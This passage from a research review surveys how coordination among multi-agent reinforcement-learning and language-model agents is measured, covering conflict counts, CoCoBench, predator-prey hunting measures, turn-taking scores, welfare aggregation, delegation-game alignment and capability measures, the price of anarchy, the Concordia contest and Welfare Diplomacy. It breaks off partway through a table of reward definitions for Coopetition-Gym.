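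This test still misses coordination through a fixed convention. If both friends always go to Luigi's, replacing A's choice with one from another night changes nothing. Their reliance on the convention shows only when one of them has to meet somebody who always goes to Fabio's.

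## Recording how a team works

A process measure counts events that happen as a team works toward a result, such as two friends meeting or missing each other. If both friends always go to Luigi's, their choices show no statistical dependence, but a diary of their evenings would still record that they met every time. A process measure requires more knowledge of the task than mutual information does, because someone has to decide which events matter.

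*Coordination Matters* sets out three steps. Researchers first find the moments when agents' choices depend on each other. They then count something observable at those moments and, where they can, divide by the number of moments, so that a long run doesn't look worse just because it gave agents more chances to clash. Finally, they read the counts alongside the team's result. The study applies its four headings to three simulated settings:

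| | Choosing tasks | Collecting food | Moving shelves in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interference** | Several agents choose one task | Attempts to lift food fail | Something blocks an agent's move |
| **Joint completion** | Tasks finished per step | Food collected per step | Deliveries per step |
| **Division of labour** | Number of different tasks taken | How evenly agents take part | How evenly agents deliver |
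| **Efficiency** | Agents that lose a turn | Delay before a ready group lifts | Steps per delivery, inactivity |

### Counting clashes over tasks

The task-choosing setting, STAT, is the simplest. Agents pick tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. They see everything and can't collide on the way, so they have little to coordinate except who takes which task. If several agents pick the same task at once, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a step.

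Let nₜ(j) be the number of agents that pick task j at decision moment t. The number of conflicts, Kₜ, is the number of tasks for which nₜ(j) is above 1. The number of agents forced to idle is

Fₜ = Σⱼ max(nₜ(j) − 1, 0).

To get the two rates, add up each count over a run and divide by the number of decision moments. Here is a short run with five agents, in which A and D win the first clashes and B wins the next:

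| Moment | Choices | Conflicts | Forced to idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C pick task 1, D and E pick task 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B and C pick task 3, E picks task 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C picks task 5 | 0 | 0 |

The run averages 1 conflict (3/3) and about 1.33 idle agents (4/3) per decision moment. The two counts can move in opposite directions. If all five agents had picked task 1 at the first decision moment, that moment would have had one conflict instead of two, but four idle agents instead of three.

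Dividing lost turns by decision moments doesn't correct for chance. Two agents that pick at random from 12 tasks lose 0.08 turns per moment on average, while five agents lose 0.77. A larger team can therefore lose turns at a higher rate even if its members choose no worse. It helps to compare each team with random agents in the same position.

The measurements under the four headings also aren't necessarily separate. In STAT, one agent takes each finished task exactly once, so the number of tasks taken over a run equals the number finished. In the published results, the score for division of labour almost exactly equals the number of tasks finished per step, divided by the number of agents.

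### Similar returns, different conflicts

The researchers trained teams with up to nine learning methods in nine versions of STAT, which gave 276 comparisons between two methods. In 121 of these, the two methods' average returns were within 1 percent of each other. Of those 121 pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 in forced idling. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold in one of the two measures. Each method appears in many pairs, so the 121 results are not independent.

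The version with five agents and 100 tasks is one of the clearest cases. Agents that learned independently earned 6,106 on average, and agents trained with MAA2C, a method that uses central information during training, earned 6,090. The independent learners lost 0.154 turns per decision moment, compared with 0.017 for the MAA2C agents, but still finished slightly sooner.

A run of this version lasts about 500 steps, and an agent that loses a clash loses one step, so although the teams did coordinate differently, the difference matters little in STAT. It would matter more if each clash damaged a robot.

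In the food-collecting game, two agents have to lift each item together. Two training methods earned nearly the same return, 0.984 and 0.994, but 53 percent of attempts to lift food failed with the first method and 19 percent with the second. Most of the first team's failures came from trying to lift before enough agents had arrived. Only about 3 percent of its attempts failed because some members of a strong enough group didn't lift.

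Process measures can also help explain why returns change. On a larger STAT grid, returns fell sharply but conflict rates changed little, which suggests that longer journeys caused the drop. Adding agents generally increased conflicts, and raised or lowered returns depending on the training method.

A low reward is weak evidence of a coordination failure. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) counted a run as a failure if its reward fell in the lowest 5 percent. In one test, two separately trained agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. They collided in 47.6 percent of failed runs and 21.7 percent of the others. So more than half of the failures involved no collision, and only about one in ten runs with a collision counted as a failure.

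### Why there is no overall score

*Coordination Matters* doesn't add its measures together, partly because the same value can have opposite meanings. Few conflicts may mean that agents divide the work well or that they hardly work at all. The events also differ between settings, and the data can't be used to work out how many blocked moves are as bad as one late lift.

Earlier research on robot teams used a single figure, the combined coordination cost. It added up the resources, such as time and fuel, that robots spent on avoiding and resolving conflicts. This is reasonable when a designer knows what each resource is worth. But the total leaves out what the robots gained by using those resources, so a team that never moves gets the best possible score, zero. It is also hard to decide how much an uneven division of work should add to the total, since it may use no extra fuel.

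### Keeping low-level skill fixed

A robot that drops a cup may look badly coordinated when it is only clumsy. *CoCoBench* reduces this problem by having language models choose from a menu of high-level actions in a simulated home, such as "pick up" or "slice". The same program then carries out those actions for every model. Each task targets one kind of coordination, and its score comes from the record of the run:

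| Kind of coordination | Score | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing tasks | min(1, M\*/M) | M is the team's finishing time, and M\* is that of a reference plan |
| Ordering steps | g(1 − v/n) | v of n order-sensitive steps break the order, and g is 1, or 0.5 if any action was illegal |
| Sharing a tool | (1 − c/a) × min(1, M\*/L) | c of a attempts to use the tool collide, and L is the number of steps taken |
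| Handing over | 1 − min(1, (o + w)/h) | h handovers succeed, the shared surface overflows o times, and a receiver waits at an empty one w times |

For example, a team that completes four handovers, overflows the table once and waits at an empty table once scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the eleven models completed, with the coordination score in brackets.

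| Kind of coordination | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cosmos3-Nano-16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing tasks | 57.3 (0.63) | 38.1 (0.50) | 95.0 (0.91) | 79.8 (0.89) |
| Ordering steps | 90.2 (0.96) | 94.7 (1.00) | 4.9 (0.45) | 37.8 (0.64) |
| Sharing a tool | 96.5 (1.00) | 93.9 (0.99) | 1.3 (0.73) | 1.7 (0.86) |
| Handing over | 94.2 (0.99) | 85.7 (0.99) | 0.0 (0.18) | 0.9 (0.44) |

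The small Qwen3-VL-8B was the best of the eleven models at dividing tasks but nearly useless at the other three kinds of coordination, a difference that an overall average would hide. This result is better evidence for separate scores than the near-zero correlations mentioned at the start of the report. Those correlations came only from GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored close to the maximum on three of the four kinds of coordination, leaving little variation to correlate.

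However, in these runs one model saw what every robot saw and chose actions for all of them. The results therefore measure how well a model plans for a team, not how well separate agents coordinate. On a smaller set of 240 tasks, four models completed 48.0 percent on average when they planned centrally. With a separate agent for each robot, they completed 39.6 percent if the agents could send messages and 36.7 percent if they couldn't.

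Fixing the low-level actions removed most of the need for vision. Models completed slightly more tasks without images (42.3 percent) than with them (40.6 percent), because the menu already named the relevant objects. Some differences in individual skill remained. On average, 54.3 percent of runs by the models with downloadable weights ended because the model broke the rules for choosing actions or ran out of steps.

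Completing a task also doesn't prove that the agents coordinated well. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1 percent of its tasks, but only 47.2 percent of its runs were free of illegal actions, so some of its successes came from shortcuts.

### Seven measures of one hunt

If several measures all capture coordination, they should mostly give similar results for the same team. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* tests this unusually carefully. Two predators hunt two prey on a small grid, and one predator can catch a prey alone. The researchers compared independent learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions, with central learning, in which a team learns the value of joint actions. Predators and prey could each use either method, and the researchers tested every pairing with three speed settings and two stamina settings. This gave 24 combinations, each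 trained ten times.

They then switched learning off, replayed the agents and took seven measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the predators' nearest prey differ |
| Catching together | How often both predators are within one step of a captured prey |
| Flanking | How often predators near the same prey are on opposite sides of it |
| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation |
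| Partner swap | How much longer captures take with a new or random partner |
| Pair beats its parts | Whether the pair gains more than its members gain separately |
| Prey spacing | How far apart the prey stay |

The sixth measure resembles the pair effect in the table of planners and coders. Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step together, either trained predator and a random partner make 0.05, and the two trained predators make 0.10. Replacing both random predators with trained ones adds 0.08 captures per step, while replacing only one adds 0.03. Replacing both therefore adds 0.08 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.02 captures per step more than the two single replacements combined.

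Random predators were also the baseline for the other predator measures, and they always faced the same trained prey. Otherwise, prey that bunch together could make any two predators look like a team. The study defines a coordinated pair as one that does better than its members do separately and also passes the test for either catching prey together or flanking.

Before measuring any trained agents, the researchers wrote down twelve predictions and a rule for judging them. A difference counted only if it went the same way in at least eight of the ten training runs, passed a significance test and reached a minimum size. They also corrected for making many comparisons. Seven measures in 24 combinations would give 168 results, and without the correction about eight of those would pass a 5 percent test by luck.

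The measures gave conflicting results. On the 5×5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations, but they flanked less often in 21. The pair did better than its parts in only two. Whether the predators appeared to work as a team therefore depended on which measure was used. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern, because they would often arrive together from the same side. Random predators often end up on opposite sides of a prey by chance, so it is hard for trained predators to flank more often than they do.

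Both combinations in which the pair beat its parts met the full definition of coordination. Both passed the corrected test with p = 0.047, the lowest value that the correction allows with ten training runs and 24 comparisons. The researchers call these results fragile because they only just passed, but no result could have passed by more. A better reason for doubt is that both results disappeared when the agents always took their best move instead of moving at random 10 percent of the time. No combination met the definition on the 8×8 grid.

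Of the eleven predictions with published verdicts, three were right, five were wrong, one was partly right, and two lacked support. The twelfth concerned an earlier version of the larger grid. The main prediction, that trained predators would coordinate little whatever their method, failed because of the two fragile results but held when agents took only their best moves. The researchers expected predators to coordinate more when they were slower than their prey or had limited stamina, but they coordinated less. Predators trained with central learning were no more coordinated by the full definition than independent learners, and they caught prey together less often in all 12 comparisons.

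The most useful case for judging the definition is a variant of central learning in which both predators act on the best joint action. With faster prey and unlimited stamina, these predators needed 23.7 steps to make their captures, compared with 40.8 for ordinary central learners. They did better as a pair than they did separately, and they flanked more than the ordinary central learners. But they caught prey together no more often than random predators did, and the researchers concluded that they did not meet the full definition. The pair still gained from hunting together, so the definition may exclude some forms of real coordination.

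### A habit that looked like teamwork

The researchers had hoped move dependence would separate predators that coordinate through their moves from those that coordinate through changes in their surroundings. But like the dependence measures in the previous section, it also rose when both predators were only reacting to the same situation.

The way the program broke ties made the problem worse on the larger grid. When predators rated several actions as equally good, some took the first on the list, a move to the right, and others chose at random. Those that took the first action showed more move dependence in all 12 combinations of learning method and setting because they were drifting the same way, but they never met the definition of coordination.

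Ties were common because the agents had too little experience. In 51 to 94 percent of visits to a position, depending on the method and setting, they had never tried the action they rated best. Which learning method looked better depended on the tie rule. At equal speed, teams of central learners took 5.5 more steps than teams of independent learners when the independent learners used the first-action rule, and 5.6 fewer when both broke ties at random. The researchers therefore recommend using the same tie rule for every method, checking how much of the task the agents have explored, and testing them against random opponents.

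### Testing a measure on known answers

When measures disagree about how well trained agents coordinate, nobody knows the right answer. One solution is to test measures on records of behaviour constructed so that the right answer is known. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) did this for turn-taking in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their game, agents repeatedly compete for a jar of honey, and an agent gets the full reward only if it arrives alone. Ideally, the n agents take turns winning in a fixed order.

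Their measure averages two scores for each agent. The frequency score compares the agent's number of wins with an equal share. The rhythm score compares its average wait between wins, r, with the ideal wait of n − 1 rounds:

rhythm = min(r, n − 1) / max(r, n − 1).

Suppose two agents win in the order ABBAABBA. Each wins four times, so both frequency scores are 1. A waits 2, 0 and 2 rounds between its wins, an average of 4/3, which gives a rhythm score of 0.75. B waits 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 rounds, counting those before its first win and after its last, so its rhythm score is 0.8. The overall score is 0.89, while perfect alternation scores 1.

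An older type of measure uses short windows of the record. With two agents, one version is the share of pairs of consecutive rounds in which each agent wins once. The next table shows both measures for these two sequences and for a third, in which A wins the first half of the game and B wins the second.

| Winners | Equality of total rewards | Frequency and rhythm | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
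| ABBAABBA | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

The third sequence is the worst turn-taking of the three, but it gets a perfect score on the newer measure. A's waits are 0, 0, 0 and 4 rounds, which average 1. The average wait is the number of rounds an agent loses divided by its number of waits, so it hardly depends on how evenly the waits are spread. For the same reason, if the ABBA pattern continued for hundreds of rounds, its score would also approach 1.

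Papadopoulos and colleagues ran several sensible tests that did not expose this problem. A programmed rotation scored almost exactly 1, and when three of five agents stopped winning for the last 90 percent of a run, the score fell to 0.11. The new measure also ranked 30 sets of real runs almost exactly as the window measures did, with correlations of at least 0.95. But most agents that failed in those runs stopped winning altogether, which lowers both frequency and rhythm, so the high correlation doesn't guarantee that the measures agree on other kinds of failure. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is less sensitive than the window measures to when wins occur. Its advantage is speed, since with ten agents it took 0.7 seconds to calculate instead of 13.

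By both types of measure, agents that had learned the game coordinated worse than agents that moved at random. With three agents, the learners scored 0.20 on frequency and rhythm, compared with 0.63 for random agents, and 0.13 on the main window measure, compared with 0.36. Rewards were shared about equally in both groups (0.92 for learners and 0.97 for random agents), so measuring equality alone would have missed the problem. Total rewards did show it, as the learners earned 52 percent of the available reward and the random agents 87 percent.

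### Idle teams and trained appearances

In the warehouse, one poor team looked good because its agents hardly did any work and so rarely got in each other's way. With four agents on the larger map, the team trained with one method had only 0.16 percent of its forward moves blocked, compared with 2.27 percent for a team trained with another method. But the first team made only 0.12 deliveries per run, while the second made 2.7.

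Dividing by opportunities doesn't always solve this. In the food-collecting game, the delay before lifting is averaged only over food that a team eventually collects, and the team with the shortest delay collected less than half of the food. For steps per delivery, a warehouse measure, lower values are meant to be better, but a team that delivers nothing gets a zero. In *CoCoBench*, a run that breaks off after one successful use of a shared tool can get full marks for sharing, since it had no collisions and took few steps. This may partly explain why Cosmos3-Nano-16B scored 0.86 for sharing a tool while completing 1.7 percent of those tasks.

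Another objection is that these measures belong to particular settings. Researchers cannot compare a rate of blocked moves with a rate of failed lifts, and *Coordination Matters* leaves the choice of events to the researcher's judgement. Gross and colleagues tried a measure that depends less on the setting. Agents that share a reward should expect about the same future reward, so a large difference between their estimates may be a warning sign. In the landmark task, starting positions with such a difference led to failure 8.5 percent of the time for separately trained pairs, compared with 5.0 percent for random starting positions. But in a game in which a knight and a wizard fight zombies, starting from such positions made no difference, and for one team of three in the landmark task, they led to fewer failures than usual. Researchers can calculate this measure in many settings, but they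 need to check it in each one.

Developers can also train agents to score well. In STAT, the researchers retrained three kinds of agents with a penalty for each lost clash. Conflict rates fell by 22.4, 11.7 and 3.8 percent, but the return, calculated without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4 percent. The agents did clash less, but this barely helped them with the task. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, a measure used in training is no longer an independent measure of the behaviour it shaped. Forced idling fell too, but it isn't an independent check either, because it counts the agents that lose the same clashes. A better check would use events that the training didn't reward or penalise, or pair the agents with new partners.

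## Comparing agents with different goals

Most of the teams in the earlier sections shared one reward, so a higher score was better for every member. When agents have different goals, an outcome can be better for one and worse for another, so a single score has to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss. Economists call such a score welfare, and its simplest version is the sum or average of the agents' payoffs.

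Suppose two agents can reach one of two outcomes. The first gives agent 1 a payoff of 4 and agent 2 a payoff of 1, written (4, 1), and the second is (1, 3). The first has the higher total, 5 against 4. Now suppose agent 2's developer records its payoffs in units half the size, which doubles agent 2's numbers. The outcomes become (4, 2) and (1, 6), and the second has the higher total, 7 against 6. The change of units doesn't affect which outcomes agent 2 prefers or which gambles it would accept.

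*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) starts from the standard result that two payoff functions represent the same preferences exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Watching an agent's choices therefore can't show which scale is right, and the total of the agents' payoffs depends on the scales someone chose when writing them down.

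### Putting payoffs on one scale

Several methods remove the arbitrary units, but each makes its own assumption about how to compare agents.

| Method | Score of (4, 1) | Score of (1, 3) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the payoffs | 5 | 4 | One unit matters equally to both agents |
| Double agent 2's payoffs, then add | 6 | 7 | One of agent 2's original units matters twice as much |
| Rescale each agent's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then add | 1 | 1 | Going from worst to best matters equally to both |
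| Multiply the gains over a fallback of 0 | 4 | 3 | Both agents get 0 if they reach no agreement |
| The same, but agent 2's fallback is 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Agent 2 gets 0.5 if they reach no agreement |

Rescaling each agent's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives a mild preference for one restaurant as much weight as a serious allergy to the food at the other. It also makes the ranking depend on outcomes that nobody chooses. If the agents could also reach (0, −7), agent 2's payoffs would run from −7 to 3, and the two original outcomes would score 1.8 and 1.25 instead of tying. Subtracting each agent's average payoff and dividing by a measure of spread depends less on the extremes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to include and how to weight them.

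The product in the last two rows is called Nash welfare. Doubling an agent's units doubles every product, so their order stays the same. But the order can depend on the fallback, which may be hard to establish. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) sets the fallback to zero for every player.

Another option is to check each agent's payoff separately instead of combining them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents cross a board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Player Red starts with mostly red chips and player Blue with mostly blue ones, so they often need to trade. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. One of the study's measures is whether both players earned more than they could have without interacting.

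Suppose Red can reach the goal alone and earn 70, while Blue can't and would earn 0. If they trade chips one for one and both take a shortest route, they earn 70 each. This outcome is equal and has the highest possible total, but it fails the test because Red gained nothing by trading. If Blue gives Red one extra chip for the help, Red earns 75 and Blue 65, and they pass. Rescaling either player's points doesn't change the result, provided that player's solo score is rescaled too. But the test is only pass or fail, so it doesn't distinguish an outcome of 75 and 65 from one of 110 and 30.

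### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues developed a fuller set of measures for situations in which people each hand a decision to a machine. They call the people principals and the whole situation a delegation game. The principals can do badly because an agent wants something different from its principal, or because it is bad at getting what it wants. The agents may also want different things from each other, or fail to reach an outcome that would be better for the group. The study proposes one measure for each of these problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets five requirements:

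1. The four measures can take any combination of values.
2. An agent and its principal are perfectly aligned exactly when they have identical preferences, and perfectly misaligned exactly when they have opposite ones. A group is perfectly aligned exactly when all its members have identical preferences.
3. Fully capable agents reach the highest welfare available to them. If each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals reach their highest welfare too.
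4. If a group is perfectly aligned, every member can have its favourite outcome at once.
5. Rescaling payoffs without changing an individual's preferences leaves the individual measures unchanged. Rescaling without changing how the group's welfare ranks outcomes leaves the collective measures unchanged.

The second half of the third requirement needs an extra condition. Suppose two principals receive payoffs of (4, 1) in one outcome and (1, 3) in another. Each agent has the same preferences as its principal, but agent 2's payoffs are twice its principal's. Agents that maximise their own total choose the second outcome, while the principals' total is higher in the first. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. To reach the principals' highest total, the agents' payoffs must also have the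 same relative sizes as the principals'.

### Two cars and two passengers

The study's main example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, route A, and a beachfront road, route B. A car gets 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. It loses 3 if both cars take A, and 2 if both take B. The passengers have their own payoffs:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
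|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on A whatever the other does. If the other takes A, it gets 3 instead of 2, and if the other takes B, it gets 6 instead of 0. Both cars taking A is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and rational cars that act separately end up with an average of 3. The best average they can reach is 4, when one takes A and the other takes B. Their ideal welfare is 6, which they would get only if each car could have A to itself at the same time.

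To compare a car with its passenger, Sourbut and colleagues first normalise both sets of payoffs. They subtract a central value and divide by a measure of size. Individual alignment is then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½ ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖,

where uᵢ and ûᵢ are the normalised payoffs of agent i and its principal, and the bars measure the distance between them. In the worked example, the central value is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoff, and the size is the largest remaining number, ignoring its sign. The distance is the largest gap in any outcome.

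| First car, second car | First car | First passenger | Second car | Second passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | −⅓ | 0 |
| B, A | −⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first passenger likes the beachfront, but the car doesn't. The largest gap between them is 4/3, so their alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = ⅓. For the second pair, the largest gap is ⅓, so their alignment is ⅚.

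Taking the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but it breaks the second requirement. An agent with normalised payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 for three outcomes would count as perfectly misaligned with a principal whose payoffs are 1, 1 and −1, though their preferences aren't exactly opposite. The study's experiments therefore use the average payoff as the central value and ordinary Euclidean distance. This version gives the two cars scores of about 0.24 and 0.90 instead of ⅓ and ⅚. Their order is the same, but the exact scores mean little unless everyone uses the same version.

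Individual capability measures how well an agent responds to whatever the others do:

ICᵢ = (payoff received − worst available) / (best available − worst available).

If the second car takes A, the first gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If the first car picks A 70 percent of the time, it averages 2.7, so its capability is (2.7 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 0.7.

Taken literally, this formula gives the car on B a score of 0 when the cars split up, because it gets 2 and could have had 3. Yet that car has helped to produce the best total. To measure individual capability fairly, a researcher has to watch each agent acting for itself, with no agreement between the agents.

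### The two cars as a group

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) ‖μ − uᵢ‖.

Here mᵢ is the size of agent i's payoffs before normalisation, so agents with larger payoffs count for more. The imaginary agent's payoffs, μ, are the sum of all the agents' centred payoffs divided by the sum of the mᵢ. For the two cars, μ is 0 when both take A, ⅓ whenever they split and −1 when both take B. Each car's largest gap from μ is ⅔, so their collective alignment is ⅓. They agree that both taking B is terrible but disagree about who should have the motorway.

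Collective capability then measures how much of the possible improvement the agents achieve together. Let w\* be the highest welfare they could reach, w₀ the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the lowest welfare in any equilibrium that allows for the agents' individual mistakes. Agents have collective capability δ if they achieve welfare of at least

w_ε + δ(w\* − w₀).

For cars that make no mistakes when acting alone, w_ε and w₀ are both 3, so an outcome with average welfare w gives δ = (w − 3)/(4 − 3):

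- If both take A, the score is (3 − 3)/1 = 0.
- If they split up, either way round, the score is (4 − 3)/1 = 1.
- If they agree to split up half of the time and both take A otherwise, they average 3.5 and score 0.5.
- If both take B, the formula gives −3, which is off the scale. Each car could have had 6 by switching, so these cars have an individual capability of 0. For such cars w_ε is 0, and their collective capability is 0 as well.

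The scaling problem returns if the second car's payoffs are doubled. Its preferences stay the same, but the cars' average payoff becomes 4.5 when both take A, 5 when only the first does, and 7 when only the second does. The outcome in which the first car has the motorway now scores (5 − 4.5)/(7 − 4.5) = 0.2 instead of 1, and collective alignment rises from 0.33 to about 0.41. This doesn't violate the fifth requirement, because the doubling changed how welfare ranks the outcomes. But the collective measures work only after someone has decided how much each agent counts. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent may have no welfare in the everyday sense. They suggest that the weights could come from the principals' instructions, or from the rate at which the agents exchange one good for another.

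Even with agreed weights, the cars can score perfectly while the passengers do poorly. Both splits give the cars a collective capability of 1, but the passengers average 3 in one split and 5 in the other.

### Testing and estimating the four measures

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best welfare. The limit has separate parts for misalignment between agents and principals, individual mistakes and a lack of collective capability, plus a remainder for mismatched scales. Good scores on some of the measures don't make up for a bad one. In the Traveller's Dilemma, for example, two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower claim, with a small bonus for the lower claimant and a small penalty for the other. Their interests are almost identical when the range of claims is wide. Yet a player can always gain by undercutting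 the other by one step, so perfectly rational players end up at the lowest claim and lose nearly everything they could have had.

The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in a small game. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. These tests show that the formulas behave as intended, but they provide little evidence about real agents, because the researchers selected outcomes that matched the scores they had chosen.

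In a second experiment, the researchers tried to estimate the measures from behaviour, using samples of outcomes and payoffs from 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes each. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate, because each observed outcome shows how much the agents and principals get from it. Capability was much harder, because it depends on what the agents could have achieved instead, and agents whose abilities never change may never show those alternatives.

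If all payoffs are at least zero, and agents show every outcome that their ability allows, collective capability can't exceed the lowest observed welfare divided by the highest. But this limit can be far above the true value. Cars with no collective capability could produce any average from 3 to 4, so the limit would be 3/4 when the true score is 0. If both cars always took A, an observer would see only 3s and get a limit of 1, the same as for cars that always split up.

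### The price of anarchy

The difference between w\* and w₀ comes from an older idea. In 1999, the computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed comparing the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium. They called the result the coordination ratio, but it is now known as the price of anarchy. With payoffs, where more is better, it is

price of anarchy = w\* / w₀.

The price of anarchy is 4/3 for the two cars, so they can lose a quarter of the best welfare by acting separately. In the game with two restaurants, each friend gets 1 in the best outcome and an average of ½ in the worst equilibrium, where both toss coins, so the price of anarchy is 2.

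This ratio depends only on the payoff table, so despite its original name, it doesn't measure how well any particular agents coordinate. It is 2 whether the friends meet every night or never. It is useful for deciding whether a game is worth using as a test. A ratio of 1 means even the worst equilibrium is as good as the best outcome, as with two robots that sort parcels in separate buildings. In that case w\* − w₀ is zero, so collective capability has nothing to measure.

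The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the car example lowers the ratio from 4/3 to 14/13, although the cars face the same choices. Collective capability avoids this problem because it compares differences between payoffs, so the added 10 cancels out.

### Scoring choices instead of payoffs

Designers who can say in advance which choices are cooperative can count those choices instead of comparing payoffs. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that aims to do this. Concordia is a platform for simulated worlds in which agents talk and act in ordinary language and a game master decides what happens next.

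The contest had five kinds of setting. In one, workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but each worker can earn a day's pay by working instead. In the other four, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over prices, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The designers call these settings cooperation-eliciting, meaning that an agent does well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain.

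Each agent played two roles. As a resident, several copies of it formed the majority and played with a few background players. This tested whether the agent kept cooperating with players who may not cooperate. As a visitor, it was alone among background players and had to recognise their habits and fit in with them. The score in Smith and colleagues' protocol is the share of all players who make jointly cooperative choices.

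This score needs no common scale for payoffs, but it depends on the designers' view of what counts as cooperative. It also reflects the other players' choices as well as the tested agent's. In a five-player game where all the background players cooperate, one visitor that refuses to cooperate still scores 4/5, while four residents that refuse score 1/5. Scores from the two roles therefore need separate baselines. It is also unclear how closely the contest followed the protocol, since an appendix says average returns across scenarios determined the final ranking.

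The contest took place in 2024, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the program around it, such as its memory and prompts. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the evaluation used scenarios and background players they hadn't seen.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Most agents did about as well as a baseline called the rational agent, or worse, and only five did significantly better.

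Before the contest, the designers also labelled each setting with the abilities it should require. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in expected score. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tests the intended abilities, but the evidence for any one ability is weak because eight labels describe only five settings. For example, the coordination label applies only to the pub setting, which also has hidden information and social networks. Low scores there could come from any of these, or from something unlabelled.

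Several teams reported much higher scores in practice than in the evaluation, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text. The results therefore describe small agents from 2024, not the limits of language models.

### Welfare Diplomacy

An earlier benchmark, Welfare Diplomacy, kept the payoffs and combined them into Nash welfare. Mukobi and colleagues created it in 2023 by changing the rules of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. In the original game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins and everyone else loses, so the whole group can't gain by cooperating. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns one point every year for each supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try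 to maximise their own points. They can all gain by disarming, but a player who disarms is easier to attack.

The researchers scored a game between seven copies of one model by multiplying the players' points per year and taking the seventh root. This rewards balanced results and gives a score of zero if any player earns nothing. With two players, using the square root, 4 points each would score 4, while 9 and 1 would score 3 despite their higher total.

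GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested, and many of the others did no better than players who moved at random. But high welfare among copies did not mean that the agents could protect themselves. Mukobi and colleagues replaced one player with an exploiter, which behaved peacefully until the others had disarmed and then attacked them with a strategy learned from ordinary Diplomacy. They measured exploitability as

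points earned by exploiting − points earned by playing like the others.

A single exploiter profited at the others' expense, and the language models kept describing it as peaceful long after it had begun to attack. The measured gain was smaller with two exploiters, partly because they shared what they captured and partly because the measure uses the gain of the less successful one. The researchers ran only five games per condition, and the models are now several generations old. Using the two measures together is still useful, because welfare among copies of the same agent can't distinguish agents that deter attacks from agents that never expect one.

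### Rankings that change with the reward

The choice of reward can also change which training method looks best. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, trained 16 learning algorithms in 20 simulated settings where agents have partly conflicting interests. The rules and basic payoffs of each setting stayed the same, but the agents learned from three different rewards:

| Reward | What agent i receives |
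|---|---|
| Private | Its own payoff, πᵢ |
| Integrated | πᵢ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼπⱼ, plus a term for effects such as trust |
| Cooperative | The average of all agents' payoffs |

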